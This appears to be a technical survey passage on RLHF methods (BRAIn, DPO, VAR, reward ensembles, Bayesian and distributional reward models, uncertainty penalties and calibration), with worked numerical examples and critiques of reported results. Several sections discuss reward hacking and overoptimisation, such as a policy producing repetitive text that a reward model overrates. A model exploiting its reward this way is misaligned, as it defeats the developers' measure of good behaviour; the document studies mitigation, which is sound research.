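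p(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ratio of two responses' chances of being good is exp((r₁ − r₂) / β), so the posterior is again the RLHF optimum. A different model of goodness would give a different target.

For each prompt, BRAIn draws n responses from a sampler q and divides them up in two ways.

- The target share aᵢ is exp(rᵢ / β) · π_ref(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x), divided by the sum of that quantity over the n responses.
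- The policy share bᵢ is π(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x), divided by its own sum.

The update sums (aᵢ − bᵢ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) over the responses, where aᵢ is a response's target share and bᵢ is its policy share. Computing the shares doesn't require Z, which cancels when the weights are rescaled. A response gains probability if its target share exceeds its policy share. The differences aᵢ − bᵢ sum to zero in every group, and all of them are zero when the policy matches the target.

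The sampler starts as the reference model, so at the first update every policy share is 1/n and the target shares depend only on the rewards. For two responses with rewards of 0 and 2 at β = 1, the target shares are 0.12 and 0.88 and the weights are −0.38 and 0.38. For rewards of 1.9 and 2.0, the weights are only about −0.025 and 0.025. DPO's weights are −0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.

The groups of four that separated GRPO from RLOO show the same sensitivity.

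| Rewards | BRAIn weights, first update | GRPO advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | −0.24, −0.23, −0.20, 0.68 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | −0.02, −0.001, −0.001, 0.03 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

BRAIn barely changes the model in response to the second group, where the differences in reward may be noise. In the first group, it lowers the probability of the response with a reward of 3, even though 3 is the average, because the target posterior assigns almost all the probability to the response with a reward of 6.

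Rescaling within a small group makes the estimate biased as a gradient of the original forward divergence. Pandey and colleagues prove that it is an unbiased gradient for a related objective, the average over groups of

Σᵢ aᵢ · log(aᵢ / bᵢ).

This is the KL divergence between the two sets of shares. It is zero only when the policy equals the target posterior, so the bias does not change the optimum.

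### How DPO follows from BRAIn

Take two responses, sample both from the reference model, and give the whole target share to the one with the higher reward. Then a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, and the divergence reduces to −log b₁. Writing out the policy share gives

−log σ(log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))),

which is the DPO loss with β = 1. (BRAIn's own β has disappeared, because it only affected how the two responses divided the target share.)

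Pandey and colleagues call this special case DPO-sft, since a reward model labels pairs of responses from the SFT model.

The derivation also shows that DPO loses information about the size of the reward difference by treating each win as total. With soft shares, the loss for rewards of 0 and 2 is lowest when the gap in log-ratios is 2, and the loss for rewards of 1.9 and 2.0 is lowest when the gap is 0.1. When the preferred response gets the whole share, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum, a problem that IPO addresses.

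### What the BRAIn experiments found

In 2024, Pandey and colleagues tested BRAIn on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic HH, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. For the dialogues they used Llama-7B, which was already an old model. They also tested statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), which uses rejection sampling to approximate the optimal policy and then uses a reward model to label pairs of the sampled responses. The table gives the share of test prompts on which each method beat the dataset's reference answer.

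| Method | HH, training reward model | HH, Mixtral | Summaries, training reward model | Summaries, Mixtral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 54.6% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| DPO-sft | 87.4% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 60.6% |
| RSO | 84.6% | 67.2% | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| BRAIn | 95.4% | 74.4% | 95.2% | 64.7% |

Mixtral, a separate language model, is a more trustworthy judge than the reward model used in training. On HH, the reward model rated DPO-sft 33 points above DPO, while Mixtral rated them equally, which suggests overoptimisation. Both judges rated BRAIn highest. When GPT-4 compared BRAIn directly with DPO, BRAIn won 44% of the HH comparisons and lost 21%. On summaries it won 42% and lost 38%, a gap that could be chance with 500 examples.

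BRAIn differs from plain DPO in its training data as well as its method, because DPO trained on human-labelled pairs while BRAIn trained on 32 reward-scored samples per prompt. DPO-sft is a fairer comparison because it used the same reward model and the same number of samples, arranged in 16 pairs. The team then changed DPO-sft into BRAIn one step at a time on HH, again with Mixtral as the judge.

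| Version | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| DPO-sft | 66.8% |
| With soft weights in each pair | 69.3% |
| With soft weights over all 32 samples | 73.9% |
| With a refreshed sampler (full BRAIn) | 74.4% |

Only the last version trains on samples from the updated policy, replacing the sampler every 250 steps. The others sample only from the starting model and so have no RL stage. Refreshing the sampler added half a point, well within the margin of error of about 1.2 points. Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains from fresh responses. But their offline method was ordinary DPO, so better use of the old samples may have provided some of the same information.

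The baseline mattered far more. BRAIn's win rate on HH, as judged by the training reward model, fell from 95.4% to 58.3% without it and to 59.1% with a baseline that was not rescaled within the group.

The implementation also departs from the theory by averaging log-probabilities over a response's tokens, but the derivation requires their sum. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a target gap of 2 in the average log-ratio is a gap of 200 in the total. At this length, the loss corresponds to the posterior for a β of 0.01, not the stated value of 1. The results show that the algorithm worked, but they do not test the posterior in the derivation.

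### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

Variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR) is a simpler way to minimise the forward divergence. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, sample from the reference model instead of the policy. The loss is then

−(exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)) · log π(y | x),

which is the SFT loss with a weight for each response. In the three-response example at β = 1, the weights for A, B and C are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65. Since the responses never change, VAR has no RL stage. It needs a trained reward model and one stage of weighted fine-tuning, which can start from either an SFT model or a pretrained one.

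VAR's weights are never negative. Du and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a loss that makes responses less likely has no lower limit and can destabilise training. Yet BRAIn lost most of its gain when Pandey and colleagues removed the baseline, which also removed the negative weights. The quality of the responses may explain the difference. Pandey and colleagues note that positive weights do no harm if every sample is good, and in one of their main experiments, Du and colleagues trained VAR only on the highest-rated response to each prompt.

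Their estimate of Z is harder to defend. To avoid extra sampling, they take a batch of B prompts with one response each, and estimate Z for prompt xᵢ as the average over the batch of

exp(r(xᵢ, yⱼ) / β) · π_ref(yⱼ | xᵢ).

Most of these terms pair a prompt with the answer to a different prompt. The reference model gives such answers extremely low probabilities, so the prompt's own response dominates the average. The exponential of that response's reward then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight and cancels, leaving about B / π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ), which does not depend on the reward. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens would lessen the problem but depart from the derivation.

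Du and colleagues justify the estimate by assuming that the responses in a batch are spread evenly over all possible responses. Reducing their batch size from eight to two lowered the average benchmark score only from 68.4 to 67.5, and sampling eight responses per prompt from the reference model gave 68.3. VAR's results therefore do not seem to depend much on an accurate Z.

The results themselves are good. The table shows average rewards on HH prompts, as scored by the reward model that VAR trained with.

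| Model | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |

For both Llama models, VAR's lead was larger when training started from the pretrained model, but for Qwen2.5 7B it was larger after SFT. When training started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, VAR had an average win rate of 71% and DPO 49%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Qwen2.5 7B had more mixed results on general benchmarks. It scored 68.9 on the coding test HumanEval after VAR, compared with 33.5 after DPO and 64.6 before tuning, but both methods lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 86 to about 74. These comparisons don't include plain SFT on the same responses, which would show how much the reward weights contribute.

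VAR scored close to GRPO and trained much faster. On Qwen2.5 3B, it scored 67.3 to GRPO's 68.2 and took 42 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 174 for GRPO. On Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 61.5 to GRPO's 60.3 and took 37 minutes per pass, compared with 188. The claimed fivefold speed-up holds only for the Llama model. VAR computes its rewards before training begins.

### Is this the right target?

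All these methods aim for the KL-penalised optimum or a similar distribution. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, argue that the RLHF objective "incentivizes degenerate, deterministic solutions" and that DPO inherits the problem. They propose treating alignment as learning an unknown target language model from preferences.

A revised version of the paper, *Beyond RLHF* (2025), presents the objection as a dilemma. A fixed β keeps the policy tied to the reference model however many comparisons people provide, while a β that shrinks towards zero as the data grows makes the policy collapse onto the highest-scoring response. Ordinary Bayesian inference avoids this because more data gradually outweighs the prior without making the answer degenerate. In RLHF, more comparisons make the reward more accurate but do not change the strength of the evidence, which β sets.

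The proposed alternative assumes that the odds of preferring one response to another equal the ratio of their probabilities under the target model, raised to a power γ. The target probabilities are then proportional to exp(r / γ), with no factor for the reference model. At γ = 1, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

RLHF with a fixed β "underfits" only if one accepts that assumption. If people prefer C to B three times out of four, it isn't obvious that a good model should answer C three times as often as B. A developer who wants the starting model's tendencies to have a permanent influence will see the fixed prior as an advantage.

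Dropping the reference model also creates a problem for real text. Suppose that 10^100 of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token responses are good and the rest are gibberish. The good responses would need rewards about 850γ higher than the gibberish to receive even half the probability. In practice, *Beyond RLHF* adds a KL penalty towards the reference model to all its objectives, which restores a prior.

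*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses a different target, the distribution of preferred responses, and trains the model on one set of preferred examples and one set of non-preferred examples. If both responses in every pair come from the reference model, this target can at most double a response's probability. In the three-response example, the target probabilities are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, much closer to the starting model than the RLHF optimum is.

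*Beyond RLHF* derives three training objectives from its assumption. Preference maximum likelihood resembles DPO with a KL penalty on fresh samples. Preference distillation trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's preference probabilities. The reverse-KL objective is the RLHF objective plus γ times the policy's entropy, which rewards varied outputs. The authors now say this last result provides "strong justification for RLHF", a considerable retreat from the original objection.

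They compared the objectives on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 judging each summary against a human-written one.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse KL (RLHF plus entropy) | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| Preference distillation | 73.8% | 83.9% |

The entropy term improved RLHF by one or two points, but results varied by about one point between random seeds. If the standard objective had been producing degenerate policies, a term that rewards variety should have made a larger difference. The three methods that use a separate reward model beat the other two by more than 20 points at both sizes.

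## Reward models that learn a distribution over rewards

The target posterior treats rewards as known, but they are estimates, and some are based on far more data than others. An ordinary reward model outputs one number per response, with no measure of its reliability. Several methods replace that number with a distribution.

### What a single score leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model already predicts the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another. But a prediction of 50% can mean either that people are evenly divided or that the training data contained nothing like these two responses.

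Uncertainty from scarce data, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In the three-response example, labellers prefer C to B 73% of the time because the reward gap is 1. An estimate of that gap has a standard error of about 0.71 with 10 comparisons and about 0.07 with 1,000.

Disagreement among people (aleatoric uncertainty) does not shrink in this way. After a million comparisons, a developer would know the 73% figure very precisely but could still predict the next labeller's choice only 73% of the time.

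Some disagreement in preference data has a cause that the data does not record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such causes "hidden context", a term that covers differences between annotators and departures from rational choice. Suppose half of users want short answers and half want long ones. A short answer is worth 2 to the first group and 0 to the second, and a long answer the reverse. An ordinary reward model would score the two answers equally. A model that learns a distribution of rewards for each answer could represent both as worth either 0 or 2, which distinguishes them from an answer that everyone values at 1.

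*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that averaging over the hidden context separately for each response loses the annotator's identity, and even that model would have this problem. In this example, the short and long answers have identical distributions, and neither shows that the people who value one at 2 value the other at 0. Recovering that link would take rewards for particular users or groups.

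Collecting more labels helps when uncertainty comes from scarce data, but not when it comes from real disagreement between people. A penalty on total variance would also discourage a response that people are known to disagree about, even if the reward model has plenty of data on it.

### Reward ensembles

One way to estimate uncertainty from scarce data is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

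Suppose four of the five models score a response at 3 and the fifth scores it at −2, while all five score another response at 1.5. The first response has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so the mean rule ranks it higher. The two cautious rules rank the second response higher, because the first response's lowest score is −2 and the variance rule with λ = 0.5 reduces its reward to 0.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In one version, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate human disagreement. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three rules improved the final true reward over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious rules did not.

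Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) removed it. A single reward model needed a larger penalty (β = 0.2) to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final true reward.

Reward errors do much more harm when β is small. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the loss from optimising a mistaken reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β, because the formula for the optimum contains the factor exp(r/β).

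In the earlier example of overoptimisation, C's true reward was 0.5 but the reward model scored it at 2. Compared with a policy that is optimal for the true rewards, the resulting policy loses 0.04 of expected true reward at β = 1, 0.20 at β = 0.5 and 0.42 at β = 0.25. (In this example the loss has to level off, because it can't exceed 0.5, the difference between always answering B and always answering C.)

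Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that if the errors of an ensemble's members are unbiased, adding members brings the policy's performance closer to what the true reward would give. If each member has an independent error of typical size 1.5, the mean of five has an error of about 0.67. At β = 0.25, an error of 1.5 multiplies a response's weight by about 400, and an error of 0.67 by about 15.

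Adding members to an ensemble does not reduce an error that all of them share, and because the members agree, the variance between their rewards does not reveal it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent because their members shared the same errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but their members still shared some errors.

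Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind of ensemble, whose members shared a pretrained model. They also mislabelled pairs at random. If human labellers consistently favour long answers, all five reward models will probably learn that preference, so ensembles may be less effective with real labels than they were in this experiment.

### Uncertainty from a single training run

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimated uncertainty from a single training run, whereas an ensemble of five reward models needs five. They trained a reward model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. They then applied the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution over the correction, centred on its trained value.

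The width of the Gaussian depends on how sharply the training objective curves around that value. If changing some combination of weights barely affects the fit, the data barely constrains that combination, and the distribution is wide in that direction. The same calculation, without a prior, gave the standard errors of 0.71 and 0.07 above for a single reward gap. Applying it to the whole correction gives every response a Gaussian reward with its own variance, which should be larger for responses unlike the training data.

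Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy trained for too long against an ordinary reward model. Asked for a company that gives back to the community, it repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model gave this answer 7.1, while the larger model that stood in for human judgement gave it −0.9. A penalty that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the reward reduced overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, but they did not test it in reinforcement learning, which had produced the repetitive answer.

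### AVA and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with examples of good behaviour and infers the reward that would explain them. Many rewards can usually explain the same examples, so the Bayesian version calculates a posterior over rewards:

p(R | examples) ∝ p(examples | R) · p(R).

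Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, each with a starting probability of 0.50. The first gives responses A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives them 2, 1 and 0. People write each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so they would write C 67% of the time under the first candidate and 9% under the second. If a person writes C, the first candidate's probability rises to 0.88. A second example of C raises it to 0.98.

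For text, there are far too many possible reward functions to compare in this way. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a variational approximation. Their method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), trains a network to output a distribution q(R) that should be close to the posterior. The posterior itself is impractical to compute, so training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

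E[log p(examples | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)),

where the expectation is over rewards drawn from q. The first term favours rewards that explain the examples, and the second keeps q near the prior. For a given prior and likelihood, the bound plus the KL divergence from q to the true posterior equals log p(examples), which does not depend on q. Raising the bound therefore brings q closer to the posterior.

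AVA treats each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. It adds two output layers, or heads, to a language model.

- The reward head outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian reward for each token.
- The Q-value head outputs a Q-value for every possible next token, which is the total reward to expect from choosing that token and then continuing.

A softmax turns the Q-values into next-token probabilities, so they also define the policy. A developer can build the Q-value head from the language model's existing output probabilities instead of starting from random weights.

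**The term that ties them together.** If the two heads are consistent, the reward for a token should equal the drop in Q-value from that token to the next:

δ = Q(current token) − γ · Q(next token),

where γ discounts later rewards. This difference is known as the temporal-difference (TD) error. For each token of an example response, AVA maximises

log π(token | text so far) − KL(q ‖ prior) + c · log q(δ),

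where c is a weight. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The last is large when the reward implied by the Q-values is likely under the reward head's distribution.

Suppose γ = 1 and the Q-values of two successive tokens are 3.0 and 2.5, which implies a reward of 0.5. If the reward head outputs a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, log q(δ) is 0.57. If it outputs a mean of −0.5 with the same standard deviation, log q(δ) is −11.8. Training can raise this value by changing the Q-values, the mean or the standard deviation.

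When trained on preference pairs, AVA raises the probabilities of the tokens in the preferred response and lowers those of the tokens in the rejected response. It also adds a term that favours a higher expected reward at the end of the preferred response. AVA can therefore learn from preference pairs or from example responses alone.

The resulting distribution does not directly measure how much data the model has seen. The KL term appears once for every token in the training data, so twice as many examples of the same kind would double every term in the objective and leave the best distribution unchanged. A posterior over one fixed set of rewards would instead narrow with the extra data, as it did in the example with two candidates.

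A method that learns a reward posterior can train the policy in a separate RL stage or learn the policy and reward together. Cai and colleagues do both with AVA. In the first case, they train both heads on a small language model, discard its policy and use the reward head to train a larger model with PPO. In the second, they apply the same objective directly to the larger model, with no RL stage.

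In the PPO version, the policy maximises the expected reward, which is the mean of the reward head's distribution. The standard deviation affects the reward model's training but does not make the policy more cautious.

### How much AVA improves results

Cai and colleagues compared AVA with the usual Bradley–Terry reward model and with Preference Transformer, which assigns rewards to individual tokens but does not learn a distribution. The table shows how often each reward model gave the preferred response a higher score.

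| Data | Reward model built on | Bradley–Terry | Preference Transformer | AVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | GPT-2 | 70.0% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Harmlessness | BART | 69.0% | 71.3% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-2 | 69.4% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Helpfulness | BART | 67.6% | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Summaries | GPT-2 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Summaries | BART | 59.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% |

AVA's gains over Bradley–Terry range from 0.3 to 7.3 points. On the helpfulness data, Preference Transformer achieved about two-thirds of AVA's gain without learning a reward distribution, so rewards for individual tokens may explain much of the improvement there.

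The effect on policies was smaller. The next table gives AVA's wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, with Llama-2-7B-chat as the policy. The rest were ties.

| Data | PPO with AVA's reward, against PPO with Bradley–Terry | Direct training with AVA, against DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 9.2% won, 9.1% lost | 13.7% won, 12.5% lost |
| Helpfulness | 1.8% won, 1.0% lost | 14.4% won, 13.2% lost |
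| Summaries | 18.5% won, 15.2% lost | 44.9% won, 44.1% lost |

Cai and colleagues describe the direct version's improvement over DPO as small. They also present AVA's results as a reduction in reward hacking, but accuracy and win rates do not measure reward hacking directly. A better test would track the true reward as the policy moves away from its starting point.

They removed parts of AVA one at a time to find out which ones matter, but several rows of the results largely repeat one another, in both the preprint and the published table. Removing the token weighting and removing the end-of-response term gave identical accuracies, to two decimal places, in five of six columns. The version without rejected responses and the version that trains only on examples also match each other in this way. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match so closely, so these rows are not good evidence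 about the parts they concern.

The row for removing inverse reinforcement learning does not have this problem. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 9.5 points, but also took out both the prior on rewards and the link to the Q-values, so the result does not show whether learning a distribution was what helped.

### Uncertainty about the factors behind a judgement

Two methods from 2026 model the reasons for a preference as probability distributions and calculate the reward from them. In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that people first decide which goals matter for a prompt and then assess the response. Their method, variational reward modelling (VRM), gives each prompt a distribution over the weights of several goals, such as honesty and helpfulness, and each response a Gaussian distribution over features such as coherence. Another network turns the weights and features into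 a reward.

The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertain proportions that add up to one. Parameters of (8, 2) and (80, 20) both give an average weight of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, but the standard deviation of each weight is 0.12 with (8, 2) and 0.04 with (80, 20).

For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of scores for safety and helpfulness. One response scores 2 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and another scores 0 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. The first response leads by 1.0 on average under both distributions, but the standard deviation of its lead is 0.60 under the first distribution and 0.20 under the second.

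VRM trains on preference pairs with an evidence lower bound (ELBO) that combines the Bradley–Terry likelihood with KL penalties on the weights and features. It also uses GPT-4's separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness to guide the weights. Removing this guidance did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so VRM's improvement does not seem to depend on giving each weight a human-readable meaning.

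VRM was 85.4% accurate on the safety questions in RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary reward model. Its gains in the other three categories ranged from 1.2 to 3.1 points. Liu, Xu and colleagues also report 92.4% for VRM and 89.0% for the ordinary model. They describe these figures in the text as accuracy on a cleaned set of UltraFeedback pairs, but label them as a total in the table.

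When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, VRM's reward raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.8% to 50.4%. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the raw win rate from 44.8% to 48.1% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 55.3% to 52.0%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also argue that VRM has a tighter theoretical bound on its error. The bound includes a penalty, calculated by summing the KL divergences for all N training pairs, dividing by about 2N and taking the square root. Because the sum also grows with the number of pairs, a larger dataset does not make the penalty vanish. If the average divergence is 1 per pair, the penalty alone is about 0.71, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. The bound is therefore informative only if the distributions stay very close to their priors.

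*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses factors that have no preset meaning. Its Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) estimates how strongly each response shows each factor, multiplies these strengths by weights shared across the dataset, and adds the results to get the reward. The strengths and weights cannot be negative, and the priors push many of them towards zero. For example, if a response has strengths of 2, 0 and 1 and the shared weights are 0.9, 0.3 and 0, its reward is 1.8. If the third factor tracks length, its zero weight stops length from affecting the reward.

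This method has produced the larger improvements in accuracy. With a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters and 40,000 training pairs, BNRM ranked 74.2% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 68.8% for Bradley–Terry and 69.9% for an ensemble. Bradley–Terry reached only 72.1% even with 400,000 pairs. With that many pairs, BNRM scored 77.0%, only slightly ahead of the best alternative, InfoRM, which compresses a response's representation to remove irrelevant features and scored 76.2%. Duan and colleagues also applied BNRM to an already strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, which raised its RewardBench score from 93.1 to 93.6.

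They also tested whether reward scores correlated with length, using pairs in which the worse response was longer and better formatted. The correlation was 0.488 for Bradley–Terry and 0.123 for BNRM. In a best-of-n test, the Bradley–Terry model showed overoptimisation and BNRM did not. This is direct evidence that BNRM makes a reward model harder to exploit, though the sparse factors may contribute more to this than the distributions over them.

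Two human experts compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers from before and after PPO with BNRM's reward. They preferred the later answers in 51% of comparisons and the earlier ones in 31%, but they judged only 50 pairs. The comparison also did not include a model trained by PPO with an ordinary reward model, so it does not show how much better BNRM is than an ordinary reward model in PPO.

The methods differ in what their distributions describe and in whether more data narrows them.

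| Method | What has a distribution? | Form | Does more data narrow it directly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace-LoRA | The learned correction to the weights | Gaussian | Yes |
| AVA | The reward for each token | Gaussian | No |
| VRM | Objective weights for each prompt, and features of each response | Dirichlet and Gaussian | No |
| BNRM | Factor strengths in each response, and shared factor weights | Weibull for both | Only for the shared weights |

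VRM's penalties grow with the number of pairs, and AVA's grow with the number of tokens. In BNRM, the penalty on the shared weights appears only once, so a larger dataset gives the likelihood more influence over them. Duan and colleagues accordingly say that the shared weights capture the model's uncertainty and the factor strengths capture ambiguity in human preferences.

### Should uncertainty raise or lower the reward?

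A policy-training algorithm still needs one number for each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two ways to compute this number from a reward distribution, with opposite effects.

The first extends the Bayesian reading of RLHF, in which a judge approves a response with probability proportional to exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, averaging the chance of approval over its distribution gives an effective reward of

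β · log E[exp(r/β)].

The effective reward is never below the mean. Suppose a response's reward is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and β = 0.5. The mean is 2, but the effective reward is 2.66 because the exponential gives more weight to the possibility of 3. The policy would therefore favour this response over one whose reward is certain to be 2.

The second treatment imagines an opponent who replaces the reward distribution with a less favourable one. The opponent pays a cost of β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The effective reward is then

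−β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

which is never above the mean. In the same example it is 1.34.

For a Gaussian distribution, the results simplify to the mean plus variance/(2β) and the mean minus variance/(2β). The table compares two responses at β = 0.5.

| Response | Mean | Variance | Averaging approval | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less certain | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| More certain | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

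Suppose both responses are equally likely under the reference model. If training uses the mean rewards, the optimal policy produces the response with the less certain reward 2.7 times as often as the other. Averaging approval raises this ratio to 16, and the worst-case treatment lowers it to 0.45. Adding a reward posterior to the Bayesian view of RLHF can therefore make overoptimisation worse, because it favours the responses whose rewards are most uncertain.

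Averaging the ordinary RLHF objective over the reward's distribution gives a third answer, which depends on that distribution only through its mean because expected reward is linear in r. Maximising the objective and updating on approval give the same policy when rewards are known but different policies when they are uncertain, so a developer has to decide which quantity to average.

**Ensemble rules as special cases.** Hahami and colleagues show that the worst-case formula includes the three ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues tested. The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the rewards are Gaussian, it gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

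The Gaussian formula can be a poor approximation for a small ensemble. For the earlier response with four scores of 3 and one of −2, the exact worst-case reward at β = 1 is −0.42, but the formula gives 0. At β = 0.25, the exact value is −1.60, but the formula gives −6, far below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimated from five scores has a typical error of about 71%.

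The link between λ and β also depends partly on a choice by Hahami and colleagues, who set two different βs equal for simplicity. One controls how far the policy may move, and the other controls how pessimistic to be about the reward. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in PPO, the formula λ = 1/(2β) would give a λ of 50. In the same study's best-of-n experiments, which had no KL penalty, the best λ was 0.5. The scale of the rewards also matters, and Hahami and colleagues offer no experiments, so the formula needs testing before a developer relies on it.

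### Is the stated uncertainty right?

Any penalty on uncertainty depends on an accurate variance. In the table above, the worst-case treatment ranks the more certain response higher. But if the reward model had overstated the other response's standard deviation by a factor of two, that response's true variance would be 0.25 and its worst-case reward would be 1.75, so it should have ranked higher.

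A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each response. For example, people should prefer the first response in 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a 70% chance of being preferred. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests the calibration of both single probabilities and probability ranges. For single probabilities, it groups pairs with similar predictions. If the average prediction in a group is 80% and people prefer the first response 72% of the time, the error for that group is 8 percentage points. For ranges, it counts an error only if the actual frequency falls outside the predicted range.

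A model that always predicted a range from 0 to 1 would pass the second test every time but would be useless. The study therefore also counts how often a model is confidently right and confidently wrong. It treats a prediction as confident if the reward ranges of the two responses do not overlap.

The study compares four methods on models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters: an ensemble of small output networks, an ensemble of LoRA corrections, a DPO model with random parts of its final layer switched off, and a Bayesian linear output layer that uses the Laplace approximation. The Bayesian layer had the best combined score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small output networks after training on UltraFeedback. Model size and initialisation mattered more than the choice of method. In particular, the two methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it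 had already been trained as a reward model.

For the two model sizes the study examined most closely, all four methods had similar calibration errors, below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.01 for ranges. The errors were similar partly because the selection procedure rejected settings with poor calibration before choosing the best of the rest.

*RewardUQ* also identifies a practical problem with ensembles. Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward, so two models can agree on every preference while one scores every response four points lower. The lowest-score rule would then use only that model's scores, and the variance would include the arbitrary shift as well as any real disagreement. The study's ensembles avoid this with a training penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero.

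Labels that record only the winner also make calibration worse. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording each labeller's confidence as a probability and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and recorded probabilities.

A reward model that is well calibrated on a benchmark may not stay so during policy training. RewardBench is a fixed set of responses, but a policy trained with RL can produce responses unlike any in it, such as the repetitive answer that scored 7.1. *RewardUQ* does not test its methods in reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether their variances would rise for such responses.

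Even a perfectly calibrated reward model cannot supply information that the comparisons lack. The limit that Aouad and colleagues prove on the achievable gain in true reward holds however a developer fits the reward, including with ensembles and posteriors. In their setting, rewards are independent across responses, so a response that appears in no comparison has an average expected reward, and a policy can gain only by choosing among the responses that do appear. Real responses share features, so a reward model can make useful predictions about responses that nobody has compared, but those predictions can also be wrong in ways that cannot be detected from the existing comparisons.

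## Which kinds of reward each method can use

Developers often want to use signals other than comparisons, such as a program that checks an answer or separate ratings for safety and helpfulness. Reward flexibility means the range of signals a method can use and whether developers can change the reward without retraining. Five tests define this more precisely.

1. Does the size of a difference in reward affect the result, or only which response scored higher?
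2. Can the reward come from any source that produces a number?
3. Can different parts of a response receive different rewards?
4. Can the method combine several objectives, with weights that the developer chooses?
5. If the developer changes the reward after training, do the responses change too?

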